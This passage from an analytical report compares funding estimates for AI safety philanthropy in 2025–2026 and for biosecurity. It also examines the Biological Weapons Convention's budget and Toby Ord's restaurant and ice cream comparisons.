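| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Plan, with over $60 million raised by August |
| SFF | 35 | 64 | Recommended grants |
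| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected size of the first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Ten months of grants, extrapolated |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | Yearly share of a multi-year pledge |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Ten months of grants, extrapolated |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly LTFF) | 1.2 | 4 | Estimate, mostly the LTFF's last $3.7 million |
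| Sum | 566 | 1,852 | |

By these totals, funding more than tripled from 2025 to 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total, so the estimated increase depends mainly on the figures for that funder.

For 2025, Manifund counted $324.3 million from Coefficient Giving's AI fund and $85 million from its general fund for global catastrophic risks. The general fund's total had dropped by $12 million in two weeks, apparently because Coefficient Giving changed the dates or categories of some grants. Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for the year. That is more than the AI fund's published grants, so the database is incomplete. It is less than Manifund's $409 million, which includes the whole general fund. The $351 million covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, but Coefficient Giving does not say in its announcement whether it also includes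 policy grants. Using this figure instead of Manifund's would lower the 2025 sum to $508 million.

Manifund's $1 billion figure for 2026 comes from *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post by Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. Muehlhauser expected to direct about that much in AI funding from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, plus more from other donors. In September, Coefficient Giving confirmed that it was on track to commit over $1 billion during the year, including $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. By mid-October, Manifund could find only about $287 million from both funds for 2026 in the public database, less than the August total alone. The missing grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

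The summer edition listed Longview's expected giving as $350 million. Manifund based this on a running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and doubled the increase to cover the full year. One large gift in the first half would have been enough to make the estimate too high. The November figure of $200 million comes from hiring material in which Longview said it aimed to move that amount. Longview has since taken the page down, and no live page gives a target for the year. Its figures for 2025 also vary. A year-end review gave over $50 million for all catastrophic risks, a staff member later wrote of over $60 million, and an August 2026 job advertisement gave over $75 million, again for all causes. Most of this money comes from donors whom Longview advises.

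The least certain of the three largest rows is for the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its zero for 2025 covers only AI safety. The foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $40.5 million in grants to American community organisations that December. In June 2026, Wojciech Zaremba said in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". Manifund based its $250 million estimate on that figure and on the foundation's plan to invest over $1 billion across all its programmes within a year.

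Zaremba's programme has four parts: defences against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. If they shared the $130 million equally, model safety would receive about $33 million. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the grants. Manifund cites a report in the trade publication Inside Philanthropy that the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes by late September, less than the $250 million in the AI safety table. Much of the rest of its money is going to medicine, including over $125 million in grants for scientific datasets announced in *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026).

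The estimates in the smaller rows vary in reliability. Of the larger ones, SFF's is the most reliable because the fund has published its recommended grants, although it cut the total by about $1.4 million within two weeks. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, plans to give "up to $100m" across all its focus areas, which include animal welfare and democracy. Astralis, which pools money from donors in several countries, has no entry for 2025, but some of the more than $30 million it distributed in its first 18 months probably belongs there. Leaving that money out would make the growth rate too high. The German investor Jan Beckers pledged €50 million to the GTR fund over three to seven years, but only in mid-September, so a full year's share is a high estimate for 2026.

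Manifund's figures for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which specialises in urgent grants, conflict. The digest gives an expected figure of $40 million for 2026, while Trace, Manifund's database of individual grants, gives an estimate of $25 million. Manifund describes such totals on the Trace site as best guesses for funders that do not report their donations, and warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels.

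### How much the faults matter

Some money appears in more than one row. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, makes grants partly with Coefficient Giving's money. The LTFF is spending most of its last $2.8 million for existing applicants through Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding round. The Tactical Opportunities Fund gave about $2.8 million through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026. Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient Giving, is providing $29 million of SFF's main round and had pledged about $5 million to Lightcone Commons. If all of this, including BlueDot's entire $11 million, were duplicated, the 2026 sum would fall by about $51 million, or less than 3%. Manifund also judges that the overlaps make little difference overall. However, Coefficient Giving and Longview both advise outside donors, and the published figures don't show whether both counted the same gift.

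Counting plans as spending affects the 2026 sum more. If Longview and Macroscopic give only as much as in 2025, Astralis stops at $60 million, the OpenAI Foundation stops at $130 million, and Trace is right about the Tactical Opportunities Fund, the sum falls by $385 million to about $1.47 billion. Removing the OpenAI Foundation altogether leaves about $1.34 billion. That is still more than twice the 2025 sum, but it assumes that Coefficient Giving reaches its $1 billion.

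That billion is committed money that grantees will spend over several years. Coefficient Giving has awarded Redwood Research more than $70 million for two years and Epoch AI, which tracks the development of AI, $68 million for three. If grantees spent every commitment evenly over the year of the award and the next, Coefficient Giving's reported figures would imply spending of about $260 million in 2025 and $676 million in 2026. Under this simple assumption, spending in 2026 is about a third less than the billion committed, but still 2.6 times spending in 2025.

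Funding also gives a rough check on the headcount. The 2025 total of $566 million averages more than $500,000 for each of McAleese's 1,100 people, including those paid by companies and governments. Multi-year grants and computing costs explain some of this, but the high average also suggests that McAleese's list is too short. With 3,000 people, the average would be about $190,000.

### When staff are scarcer than money

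Muehlhauser's post suggests that money is not the field's main constraint. According to the post, dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but too few people could find and assess projects. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, much of which would otherwise go unspent for another year.

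A commenter who sometimes evaluates grants for SFF found this hard to believe. The commenter named five established organisations that could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient Giving did not fund them when SFF's temporary evaluators moved millions of dollars after a month or two of work. Muehlhauser replied that some groups wanted a wider range of donors, some were waiting for a review, and others could use more money well but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. He added that staff spent much of their time working out which new organisations were needed and finding people to start them, which takes far longer than responding to applications.

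The disagreement affects how donors should use the totals. If Muehlhauser is right, donors who rely on the same few grantmakers add less than the logarithmic formula implies, because their money may wait to be granted. Donors who can find and assess projects themselves would add more. The commenter's examples suggest that simple grants to established groups were still available in 2026, though Muehlhauser's reply implies that at least some would achieve less than the average grant.

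### Money from governments and companies

The digest covers philanthropic spending, so it omits the budgets of government AI institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute began as a taskforce with £100 million (about $130 million). Its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started with up to $10 million from Congress for the 2024 fiscal year. McAleese's total for 2024 leaves out both. If the British institute had spent the whole £100 million in one year, it would have more than doubled that total. The omission matters less now because private giving has grown, and the same spending would add only 7% to the 2026 sum.

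McAleese's headcount, by contrast, includes government staff: 75 people at the British institute, 10 at the American one and 50 at the European AI Office, together 12% of the 1,100. A consistent comparison of the field's money with its workforce requires either adding these bodies' budgets or removing their staff.

Adding public money to the digest would create new overlaps. The British institute's Alignment Project is a pooled research fund of more than £27 million. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the published total doesn't list their contributions separately. Manifund also leaves out company safety teams and NVIDIA's commitment of $250 million worth of computing over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. At $50 million a year, NVIDIA's contribution would be larger than the amounts in seven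 of the table's rows.

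## Biosecurity estimates and the discount applied to health spending

Governments fund most biosecurity work but only a small part of AI safety. They spend billions of dollars a year on vaccines, laboratories and disease surveillance, and much of this work deals with influenza, drug-resistant infections or known weapons such as anthrax. Only part of it would help in a pandemic severe enough to threaten civilisation. Any estimate of spending on the worst pandemics therefore depends on how much of these budgets it includes, and published global totals range from about $1 billion to about $130 billion a year.

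In 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* (2020), Gregory Lewis, who studied biological risks at the Future of Humanity Institute, set the rough threshold for such a risk at an event that kills 10% of the human population, or about 800 million people today. Antimicrobial resistance doesn't qualify, because the worst case Lewis cites is 100 million deaths over 35 years, and humanity survived most of its history without antibiotics. Lewis also thought COVID-19 very unlikely to threaten extinction. A health ministry could therefore save many lives while doing little to reduce the risk Lewis meant.

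### Lewis's $1 billion

Lewis put current spending in the billions of dollars a year and reduced it to about $1 billion with what the profile's summary calls a "guesstimated quality adjustment". To show the scale of existing efforts, Lewis cited the roughly $3 billion that the US government planned to spend on biosecurity in 2019. The summary does not give the fraction of the budgets that Lewis kept, but it must have averaged less than about a third, because other governments spend money on biosecurity too.

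Readers can check the $3 billion against federal budgets, although the total depends on which programmes are counted as biosecurity. The fraction is a judgement, and Lewis presented it as one.

80,000 Hours' newer profile, *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, explains in a note that most of the $1 billion comes from work that does not explicitly target catastrophic biological risks but is unusually useful for reducing them. This departs from 80,000 Hours' usual rule of counting only direct effort. Lewis contrasted biosecurity with the tens of millions of dollars a year going to AI safety, but published AI totals such as Farquhar's made no allowance for indirect work, so a like-for-like count would have shown a smaller gap.

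Lewis rated the problem only "somewhat neglected" and did not base the case on the total. A large field can still offer good opportunities, so Lewis looked for direct evidence of them. The World Bank had estimated that investing $1.9–3.4 billion in joint programmes for human and animal health would make pandemics 20% less likely, with an economic return of 14–49%. Lewis thought this optimistic, but doubted that optimism explained all of the apparent return. The estimate covers pandemics in general, so it provides little information about those above the 10% threshold.

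For the most extreme cases, Lewis used a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of human extinction from biological threats by 1%. On their estimates of that risk, the absolute reduction would be between 0.02 and 2 in a million. The programme would cost as much as 250 years of spending at Lewis's adjusted rate, and the case for it depends heavily on counting people who could live in the future.

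### From $1 billion to $130 billion

Lewis's profile was long and technical, and by October 2022, 80,000 Hours also had a shorter one, Koehler and Hilton's *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* (2022). The neglectedness entry in its June 2026 version lists American biodefence spending of $17 billion in 2019 and $27 billion in 2026, and worldwide spending of around $130 billion on preventing and mitigating outbreaks. Lewis's $1 billion figure appears only in the second note. 80,000 Hours still gave the same headline figures in November.

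On the old points table, $1 billion scores 4 for neglectedness and $130 billion scores slightly below zero, off the bottom of the scale. The difference arose because 80,000 Hours moved from an adjusted figure for the worst pandemics to an unadjusted one for outbreaks of every kind, not because spending grew 130-fold in six years. It still ranks catastrophic pandemics among the most pressing problems because it says work aimed specifically at them remains especially neglected. The main text makes this claim alongside a spending total for the broader field, and the figure that matches the claim is in the notes. 80,000 Hours' general ranking article gives a different figure of less than $10 billion from all sources for reducing the chance of the worst pandemics.

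The $130 billion comes from *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by an analyst under contract to Open Philanthropy. The analyst spent no more than 40 hours on the project, mostly on foundations, and only about three on the calculation that produced the worldwide total. It has four steps:

1. The world spends about $9.8 trillion a year on health, of which governments spend $7.7 trillion.
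2. Governments devote roughly 1% of their health spending to biosecurity.
3. That comes to about $100 billion.
4. Total health spending is 1.27 times government health spending, so all biosecurity spending is about $127 billion, or $130 billion after rounding.

The third step rounds up generously. One per cent of $7.7 trillion is $77 billion, which would give a world total of $98 billion. The 1% is also doubtful. The analyst took an average of about 1.5% for the United States and Britain and lowered it because most countries spend less. But for the United States, the analyst used $88.2 billion as the yearly budget. A reader pointed out that the Biden administration had requested this sum to spend over five years, and that about $23 billion was a better figure for annual spending.

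The analyst corrected the American figure in April 2024 and accepted that $100 billion was effectively an upper bound for governments, and that the true figure was perhaps half that or less. At half, the world total would be about $64 billion. But the post's summary still gave $130 billion, which 80,000 Hours quotes as a central estimate.

Nobody added up individual budgets to reach this total, so there is no list of what it contains. The analyst defined biosecurity loosely, as work to prevent outbreaks or limit their effects, and called drawing exact boundaries "a doomed project". The study's section on foundations counts vaccines, disease surveillance, basic research on how pathogens cause disease, influenza, the response to COVID-19, and antimicrobial resistance, which Lewis had explicitly excluded. Under this definition, the analyst was about 70% confident that the total was within a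 factor of two or three of the true figure. Allowing for doubt about the definition itself, the analyst put the uncertainty closer to a factor of five.

### What the United States spends

American budgets are better documented, but their totals also depend on what is counted as biodefence. Sell and Watson (2013) reviewed the civilian biodefence budgets of nine federal departments and agencies for the 2014 fiscal year. They found that 88% of the money went to programmes that also served other goals, such as public health, and 12% to programmes solely for biodefence.

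For spending in recent years, 80,000 Hours recommends *Biodefense Budget Breakdown* (2023), a set of charts from the Council on Strategic Risks, an American security research institute. The reader who corrected the forum post says the charts' totals include the Department of Defense and the health agencies. The table compares the published US figures.

| Year | Amount | Coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
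| 2014 | $0.84 billion | Civilian programmes solely for biodefence | Sell and Watson |
| 2014 | $6.69 billion | All civilian programmes with a biodefence goal | Sell and Watson |
| 2019 | $3 billion | Planned biosecurity spending | 80,000 Hours (Lewis) |
| 2019 | $17 billion | Biodefence | 80,000 Hours |
| 2023 | $24.3 billion | Biodefence, including defence agencies | Council on Strategic Risks, as the forum post quotes it |
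| 2026 | $27 billion | Biodefence | 80,000 Hours |

80,000 Hours has therefore published two figures for the same country in the same year, one nearly six times the other. Most likely, the $3 billion covers mainly dedicated programmes and the $17 billion a much wider set, which is the distinction Sell and Watson drew. The choice of figure matters for Lewis's discount, because a discount from one estimate isn't valid for a budget from another. A third of $3 billion is $1 billion, but a third of $17 billion is $5.7 billion. Reaching $1 billion would mean keeping only 6% of the $17 billion, or less than 1% of $130 billion.

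Estimated spending rose from $17 billion to $27 billion in seven years, an increase of 59%, or 6.8% a year, some of it presumably inflation. The 2023 figure fits this trend reasonably well, but suggests that most of the increase came early. Spending rose by 43% from 2019 to 2023 and by only 11% over the next three years, if all three figures count the same kinds of spending.

The clearest evidence for fiscal 2026 concerns medical countermeasures, the drugs, vaccines and equipment that a government buys or develops for emergencies. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the US health department, coordinates them. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) covers 2025–2029. Its covering letter describes the contents as an assessment of need that does not replace the amounts in the president's budget request,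 so funding can fall short of the assessed need without having been cut.

ASPR's own funding did not fall much in 2026. Its *FY2026 Operating Plan* (2026), drawn up after Congress had set the agency's budget, shows small increases in most of the large programmes. Research, development and procurement rises from $3.135 billion to $3.208 billion. Within that, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which pays companies to develop countermeasures, gains $35 million to reach $1.05 billion, and the national stockpile gains $20 million to reach $1 billion. Operations and emergency response lose $15 million. ASPR accounts for less than a seventh of the $27 billion, so its plan is not enough to confirm that total or rule out larger cuts at other agencies.

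In the same plan, the programme for "Disease X", a term for a pathogen that nobody has yet identified, stays at $10 million, or 0.3% of research, development and procurement. That percentage is too low as an estimate of the share relevant to unfamiliar threats, because a vaccine technology developed for influenza could also work against a new pathogen. Other agencies also have relevant projects. 80,000 Hours mentions federal money in 2026 for a "biothreat radar" to detect unknown pathogens early.

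### How much ordinary preparedness helps

In *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a 121-page Founders Pledge guide for donors, Christian Ruhl argues that the worst threats get a disproportionately small share of spending. The guide draws on funding data and interviews with officials and experts, some conducted in 2023. Ruhl argues that disease outbreaks are heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme events do more damage than many smaller ones put together. Yet governments and traditional foundations direct most of their money at milder or more familiar dangers, so a donor who funds work on the extreme cases adds to a smaller pool of money.

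For the second step, Founders Pledge relies partly on people who have worked inside government. A former senior American policymaker told Ruhl that without philanthropists this work is "not going to get funded". Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND and a former White House official, described policymakers as tired of hearing about the pandemic and of paying for it. Founders Pledge's *Our biosecurity and pandemic prevention strategy in a nutshell* adds that the US government has traditionally developed a countermeasure for each threat on a list of known ones, an approach an attacker could defeat by choosing something not on the list. These sources are well informed, but Founders Pledge also raises money for a fund that makes grants in this area.

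Their evidence supports the claim in Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks* that most government spending "does not target the most extreme pandemic scenarios". But 80,000 Hours points out that many of the best preparations for ordinary outbreaks also reduce the worst risks. A reader of the forum post made the same objection, citing vaccine research and stronger health systems in poor countries.

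How much health programmes help depends on the pathogen. A vaccine programme may be very useful against a natural influenza pandemic but nearly useless against a virus engineered to evade vaccines. For this reason, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expects the best defences against engineered pandemics to come from physics and engineering. A good respirator, for example, filters out particles whatever they contain. An analyst who worries mainly about natural pandemics should therefore count a larger fraction of health budgets as biosecurity spending than one who worries about deliberate attacks, even if both start from the same budget figures.

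The size of a budget is also a poor guide to whether it has covered the obvious needs. Blueprint Biosecurity, a research group, estimated that stockpiling enough reusable respirators for the world's essential workers would cost about $50 billion over 20 years, or $2.5 billion a year. That is more than double Lewis's adjusted total but only 2% of $130 billion. Many countries still have inadequate stockpiles, according to 80,000 Hours.

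The other half of Founders Pledge's argument, that extreme pandemics account for most of the expected harm, is open to challenge. *Cost effective pandemic preparedness*, a forum post by a researcher who advised government on COVID-19, estimates from the historical record that pandemics kill an average of 1.6 million people a year at today's population. Charities can save a life by other means for around $5,000, so preventing all of those deaths would be worth at most $8 billion a year to a donor. Rich governments will pay $1 million or more per life, so they should spend far more. The researcher finds the scenarios for social collapse very speculative and wants cost-effectiveness figures before anyone redirects significant resources towards them.

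In a forecasting tournament that 80,000 Hours regards as the best available source, the median estimates for a biological event killing at least 10% of humanity by 2100 ranged from about 1% to 3%. As a rough calculation, multiplying those probabilities by the minimum toll of 800 million deaths and spreading the result over 75 years gives about 110,000 to 320,000 expected deaths a year, or 6–17% of the total once the historical average is added. Foundations give the worst pandemics about 4% of their biosecurity money, so by this measure the share is too small by a factor of about 1.5 to 4. The factor rises if the typical catastrophe would kill far more than 10%, and it becomes enormous if the analyst also counts future generations. The historical average includes no engineered pandemics, so it cannot be used to rule one out.

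The disagreement over neglectedness is largely a disagreement over scale. If the sceptical researcher is right, there is little reason to discount ordinary preparedness and the unadjusted world total is the one to use, whereas most of that total is irrelevant if Lewis and Ruhl are right.

### Philanthropic money

Foundation spending is easier to count than government spending. The forum analyst searched for funders by topic, looked through annual reports and grant databases, and set lower and upper bounds for each funder's yearly biosecurity giving. The table shows the funders with averages of $10 million or more. Most of the records date from after 2020.

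| Funder | Lower bound, $ million | Upper bound, $ million | Average, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Trust | 374 | 374 | 374 |
| Gates Foundation | 194 | 462 | 328 |
| Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) | 27 | 327 | 177 |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | 17 | 202 | 109 |
| Rockefeller Foundation | 32 | 45 | 38 |
| FluLab | 26 | 37 | 32 |
| Open Philanthropy | 30 | 30 | 30 |
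| Skoll Foundation | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | 3 | 34 | 19 |
| Fondation Mérieux | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Effective Giving | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Adding smaller funders gives a range of $780 million to $1.6 billion. The analyst settled on about $1 billion after a second calculation from total health philanthropy, and 80,000 Hours uses the same amount for philanthropic spending on pandemics in its ranking article. Lewis's figure is also $1 billion, but this is a coincidence. Lewis estimated the useful part of all spending, including governments', while the analyst estimated everything foundations give to biosecurity, loosely defined.

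The first four funders supply more than four-fifths of the money, and the estimates for two of them have very wide ranges. CEPI, which finances vaccines against epidemic diseases, receives grants from the Gates Foundation, and the analyst could not tell how much of CEPI's spending the Gates row already included. The lower bound assumes complete overlap, and the upper bound assumes no overlap.

Very little of the $1 billion goes specifically to catastrophic risks. The analyst first estimated $42 million, then revised this to $38 million after a reader found an error in the spreadsheet. The estimate covers giving by four funders connected with effective altruism: Open Philanthropy, Effective Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($1.7 million) and Founders Pledge ($1 million). The best published figure for philanthropic spending on catastrophic biological risk is therefore about $40 million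 a year for roughly 2020 to 2023, with around three-quarters of it from Open Philanthropy.

This method classifies money by funder, so it counts everything from Wellcome or Gates as zero, however useful. If 5% of the other foundations' giving helped against the worst pandemics, it would add about $57 million and more than double the total. The analyst also judged, without great confidence, that effective altruism supplies over 80% of philanthropic funding specific to catastrophic biological risks. The analyst based this on a search that found hardly any such work without a grant from the movement. The analyst expected that governments, especially the US government, spend more on this work than all philanthropists combined.

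Later records are incomplete. A reader of the post counted $191 million in Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants up to February 2024. The fund has since been renamed Coefficient Giving, and its page shows more than $260 million in over 140 grants, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The difference of about $70 million over roughly two to three years is consistent with the analyst's $30 million a year. The public database omits some awards, so the true amount could be higher.

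The smaller funding sources have been less steady. FTX's collapse took millions of dollars out of the field. Founders Pledge gave $3 million to help launch the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which develops safeguards for biotechnology, but Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) records only $1.67 million in grants that year across nuclear, biological, AI and other catastrophic risks. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants, which include defences against engineered pandemics, could change the total considerably from 2026.

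Another reader questioned why Open Philanthropy wanted the estimate. The reader argued that neglectedness helps find promising fields early on, but that a funder that had already spent $191 million should measure what its next grant would achieve. The analyst shared some of this caution and warned against using funding levels to choose between particular biosecurity projects, because the value of each project depends on which pathogen appears and where.

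Some of the money is also hard to assign to one field. Work to stop people using AI to design pathogens often appears in AI safety budgets, which the analyst did not search. The analyst guessed that explicit work on the subject received $1 million to $10 million a year, and had trouble finding any that effective altruist funders were not already paying for.

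## Toby Ord's comparison of the Biological Weapons Convention with a restaurant

Some well-known neglectedness figures describe a single institution instead of a field. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord wrote that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning biological weapons that has been in force since 1975, had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. In the same passage, he also wrote that humanity spends more on ice cream each year than on making sure the technologies it develops do not destroy it.

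In his endnote, Ord takes the $1.4 million from the convention's own support unit and the restaurant figure, $2.8 million, from McDonald's accounts. The $2.8 million is the average cost of running a restaurant for a year, which is a fairer match for a treaty budget than sales would be. Sales were higher, so using them would have widened the gap. The average covers only restaurants that McDonald's runs itself, fewer than one in ten. Franchisees run the rest, and their costs do not appear in the company's accounts.

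### What the budget pays for

The member states' dues pay for meetings and a small secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit. The United Nations' 2011 *Estimated costs of the intersessional programme of the Convention* lists the unit and annual meetings of experts and governments as the main items. The unit has existed since 2006 and works from the Geneva branch of the UN's disarmament office. It had three staff at the time of Ord's book.

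The unit described its role in a background paper for a UN conference, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025). The unit organises meetings, encourages more countries to join the treaty and runs a database that matches requests for help with offers. It also collects the annual declarations in which governments list their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. It has no inspectors to check these declarations, and no international organisation exists to implement the treaty.

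In *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2024), the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs reports that almost two-thirds of members pay less than $1,000 a year, and many poorer countries pay less than $100.

This budget excludes most of the work that the treaty requires. Each government pays to write and enforce its own laws against biological weapons, prepare its declarations and employ its diplomats. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists 119 national delegations. If each delegation spent an illustrative $10,000 on travel and staff time, that meeting alone would have cost governments about $1.2 million. The budget also excludes national biodefence programmes, which are thousands of times larger.

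It is harder to decide whether to count voluntary contributions, because they pay for work on the convention itself. The European Union has given over €14 million since 2006, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, or about €0.7 million a year. The Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* records a Canadian grant of C$4.5 million from March 2026 to March 2029, or about US$1 million a year, for legal help and training in Africa, Asia and the Pacific.

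### The budget since Ord wrote

At their 2022 review conference, normally held every five years, the members added a fourth post to the support unit and set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group meets for 15 days a year, on top of the three-day annual meeting. By 2024 the budget had risen to just over $2.1 million, about 50% more than Ord's figure. The 2026 schedule has the same 18 days of meetings, so there is no obvious reason for the cost to have changed much since.

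Restaurants have become more expensive to run too. McDonald's accounts for 2023 show expenses of about $8.2 billion at roughly 2,100 company-run restaurants, or a little under $4 million each.

| | Ord's figures | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Convention's annual budget | $1.4 million | $2.1 million (2024) |
| Posts in the support unit | 3 | 4 |
| Expenses of an average company-run McDonald's | $2.8 million | $3.9 million (2023) |
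| Budget as a share of restaurant expenses | 50% | 54% |

The comparison still holds by almost the same margin, but only if it excludes voluntary contributions. Adding the Canadian grant and the EU's average contribution would bring the total to about $4 million a year, roughly the cost of the restaurant.

The unit's staff has also grown slightly beyond the budget. The report of the December 2025 meeting lists five officers and an intern, one officer more than the members agreed to in 2022. Voluntary contributions may pay for the fifth officer.

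The convention does not always receive the money it budgets for. The UN requires cash in hand before it commits to meetings or staff contracts, so late payments can stop the work. The Arms Control Association's *BWC Meeting Stumbles Over Money, Politics* reports that Brazil, Venezuela, Nigeria, Libya and Argentina owed more than three-quarters of the unpaid contributions in 2018. To save money, that year's meeting replaced a day of formal proceedings with informal talks without interpreters.

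The members responded by creating a reserve, the Working Capital Fund. It held about $275,000 in November 2019, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project, a network that reports on the convention's meetings. That was enough for about ten weeks of spending at the budget Ord cited. Five years later, delegates were still calling for prompt payment, and CBW Events' *End of the first week* (2024) describes the financial problems as eased but not solved.

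### A treaty with inspectors

The treaty banning chemical weapons is a more informative benchmark than a restaurant because it has a similar purpose and a full-scale organisation to enforce it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). The total is about $95 million at $1.15 to the euro, or 45 times the Biological Weapons Convention's budget.

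The OPCW uses this money to inspect chemical plants, verify the destruction of old weapons and investigate alleged attacks. It carried out all 200 industry inspections it had planned for 2024, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, and it plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. It has trouble collecting dues as well, with 32 members in arrears in late 2025, but it can still run a large programme on a budget this size.

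The gap between the two budgets reflects what governments have agreed to. Members of the biological convention have never accepted routine inspections, so the support unit could not start them even if a donor offered to pay. At the December 2024 talks, the United States proposed a lean organisation costing around half as much as the OPCW, which would be about €41 million, more than 20 times the convention's current budget. Its staff would make compulsory "familiarization visits" to biodefence sites and highest-containment laboratories. Several delegations wanted to know more about the visits before considering the idea.

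### Whether more money would reduce the risk

After attending the convention's December 2023 meetings, one observer doubted that extra funding would achieve much. Delegates agreed that the convention was underfunded but made no progress on increasing its funding. A dispute over whether bodies such as NATO and the EU could take part then took up most of the annual meeting. The observer expected a country to break the treaty if it saw a major strategic advantage in doing so, and thought a few million dollars more would not prevent this.

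The observer had a more specific doubt about inspections. A weapons laboratory can be small and look like any other, and American delegates argued that the world has more than 10,000 biological laboratories. At the OPCW's rate of 210 inspections a year, visiting 10,000 sites once would take about 48 years. An inspector might also not be able to tell weapons work from legitimate research. Inspecting only the highest-containment laboratories, as the United States later proposed, would make the task manageable but miss a programme hidden in an ordinary building.

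The best reply is that the convention costs very little and is useful for reasons other than catching cheats. People who answered the observer argued that it works mainly by maintaining a norm. Governments publicly recommit to the ban every year, and the meetings may be the only place where experts can warn all of them together about new biological risks. CBW Events adds that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many commentators feared 50 years ago, and gives the convention much of the credit. The convention's role is hard to verify, since countries may have avoided these weapons because they are unreliable. The observer accepted much of the reply and still wanted a larger convention, but no longer considered it a top priority.

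As a rough calculation, suppose a biological catastrophe would kill 800 million people, the threshold Gregory Lewis used, and that donors can save a life elsewhere for $5,000. Preventing the catastrophe would then be worth $4 trillion, so an extra $1 million a year for the convention would be worth spending if it cut the annual probability of catastrophe by one in four million. Nobody has shown that the money would achieve even that. But because such a small reduction would be enough, doubts about enforcement do not by themselves make the spending a bad use of money.

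Lack of political agreement currently limits the convention more than lack of money. In December 2024 a single country blocked a recommendation to hold a special conference, which would have set up one body to review scientific developments and another to arrange international assistance. At the annual meeting in December 2025, countries could not agree on a programme of work, and the meeting closed on the first of its three days. Delegates had settled most of a new text by August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), but had only five working days left, from 7 to 11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned that the process could implode if they failed. If they succeed, the support unit will be able to use extra money immediately, because it will need more staff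 to run the two new bodies.

The restaurant comparison shows that governments have given one important institution very few resources, but it is not an estimate of total biosecurity spending. Lewis's discounted estimate of $1 billion a year for the field is about 700 times the $1.4 million Ord cites for the convention, and the two sums are nearly six points apart on the old 80,000 Hours points table. A reader who mistook the convention's budget for the whole field's would greatly overestimate the value of an extra dollar.

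A small budget also doesn't show how large the danger is. Thorstad (2023), a philosopher critical of Ord's estimates, accepts in the series *Exaggerating the risks* that the convention has a minuscule staff and no effective way to monitor compliance, but argues that these weaknesses do little to support Ord's estimate of a 1-in-30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100. They could explain why existing defences might fail to stop a catastrophe, but separate evidence is needed to show that anyone could cause one.

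### The ice cream claim

Ord's second comparison, with ice cream, does involve a total. In the endnote, he puts the global ice cream market at $60 billion in 2018, using an estimate from the market research firm IMARC. That is about 600 times his estimate of around $100 million a year for existential risk, which counts only spending aimed at reducing that risk. The ice cream figure would still be larger if the $100 million estimate were too low by a factor of 100.

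The gap has since narrowed. Based on the sum computed earlier from Manifund's digest, philanthropic funding for AI safety alone could reach about $1.85 billion in 2026, more than 18 times Ord's estimate for all existential risks. Adding Lewis's $1 billion for biosecurity brings the total to about $2.9 billion, or 5% of the 2018 ice cream market. Even if ice cream sales had not grown since 2018, government spending and funding for other risks would have to add $57 billion to make Ord's claim false.

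The ice cream claim is much weaker if the count includes spending with broader aims. Climate initiatives receive about $1.6 trillion a year, 27 times the ice cream figure, and climate change is a danger that technology created. Ord leaves out most of this money because it is not aimed at the most extreme outcomes. This fits the definition in the endnote, but a reader who sees only the ice cream sentence would not know that the definition excludes nearly all climate spending.

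Health budgets are a less serious problem for the claim. The estimate of $130 billion a year for preventing and managing outbreaks is more than double the ice cream market. The correction that its author accepted would reduce it to roughly the size of that market. But much of the money goes to natural diseases, whereas Ord's sentence is about technologies that people develop.

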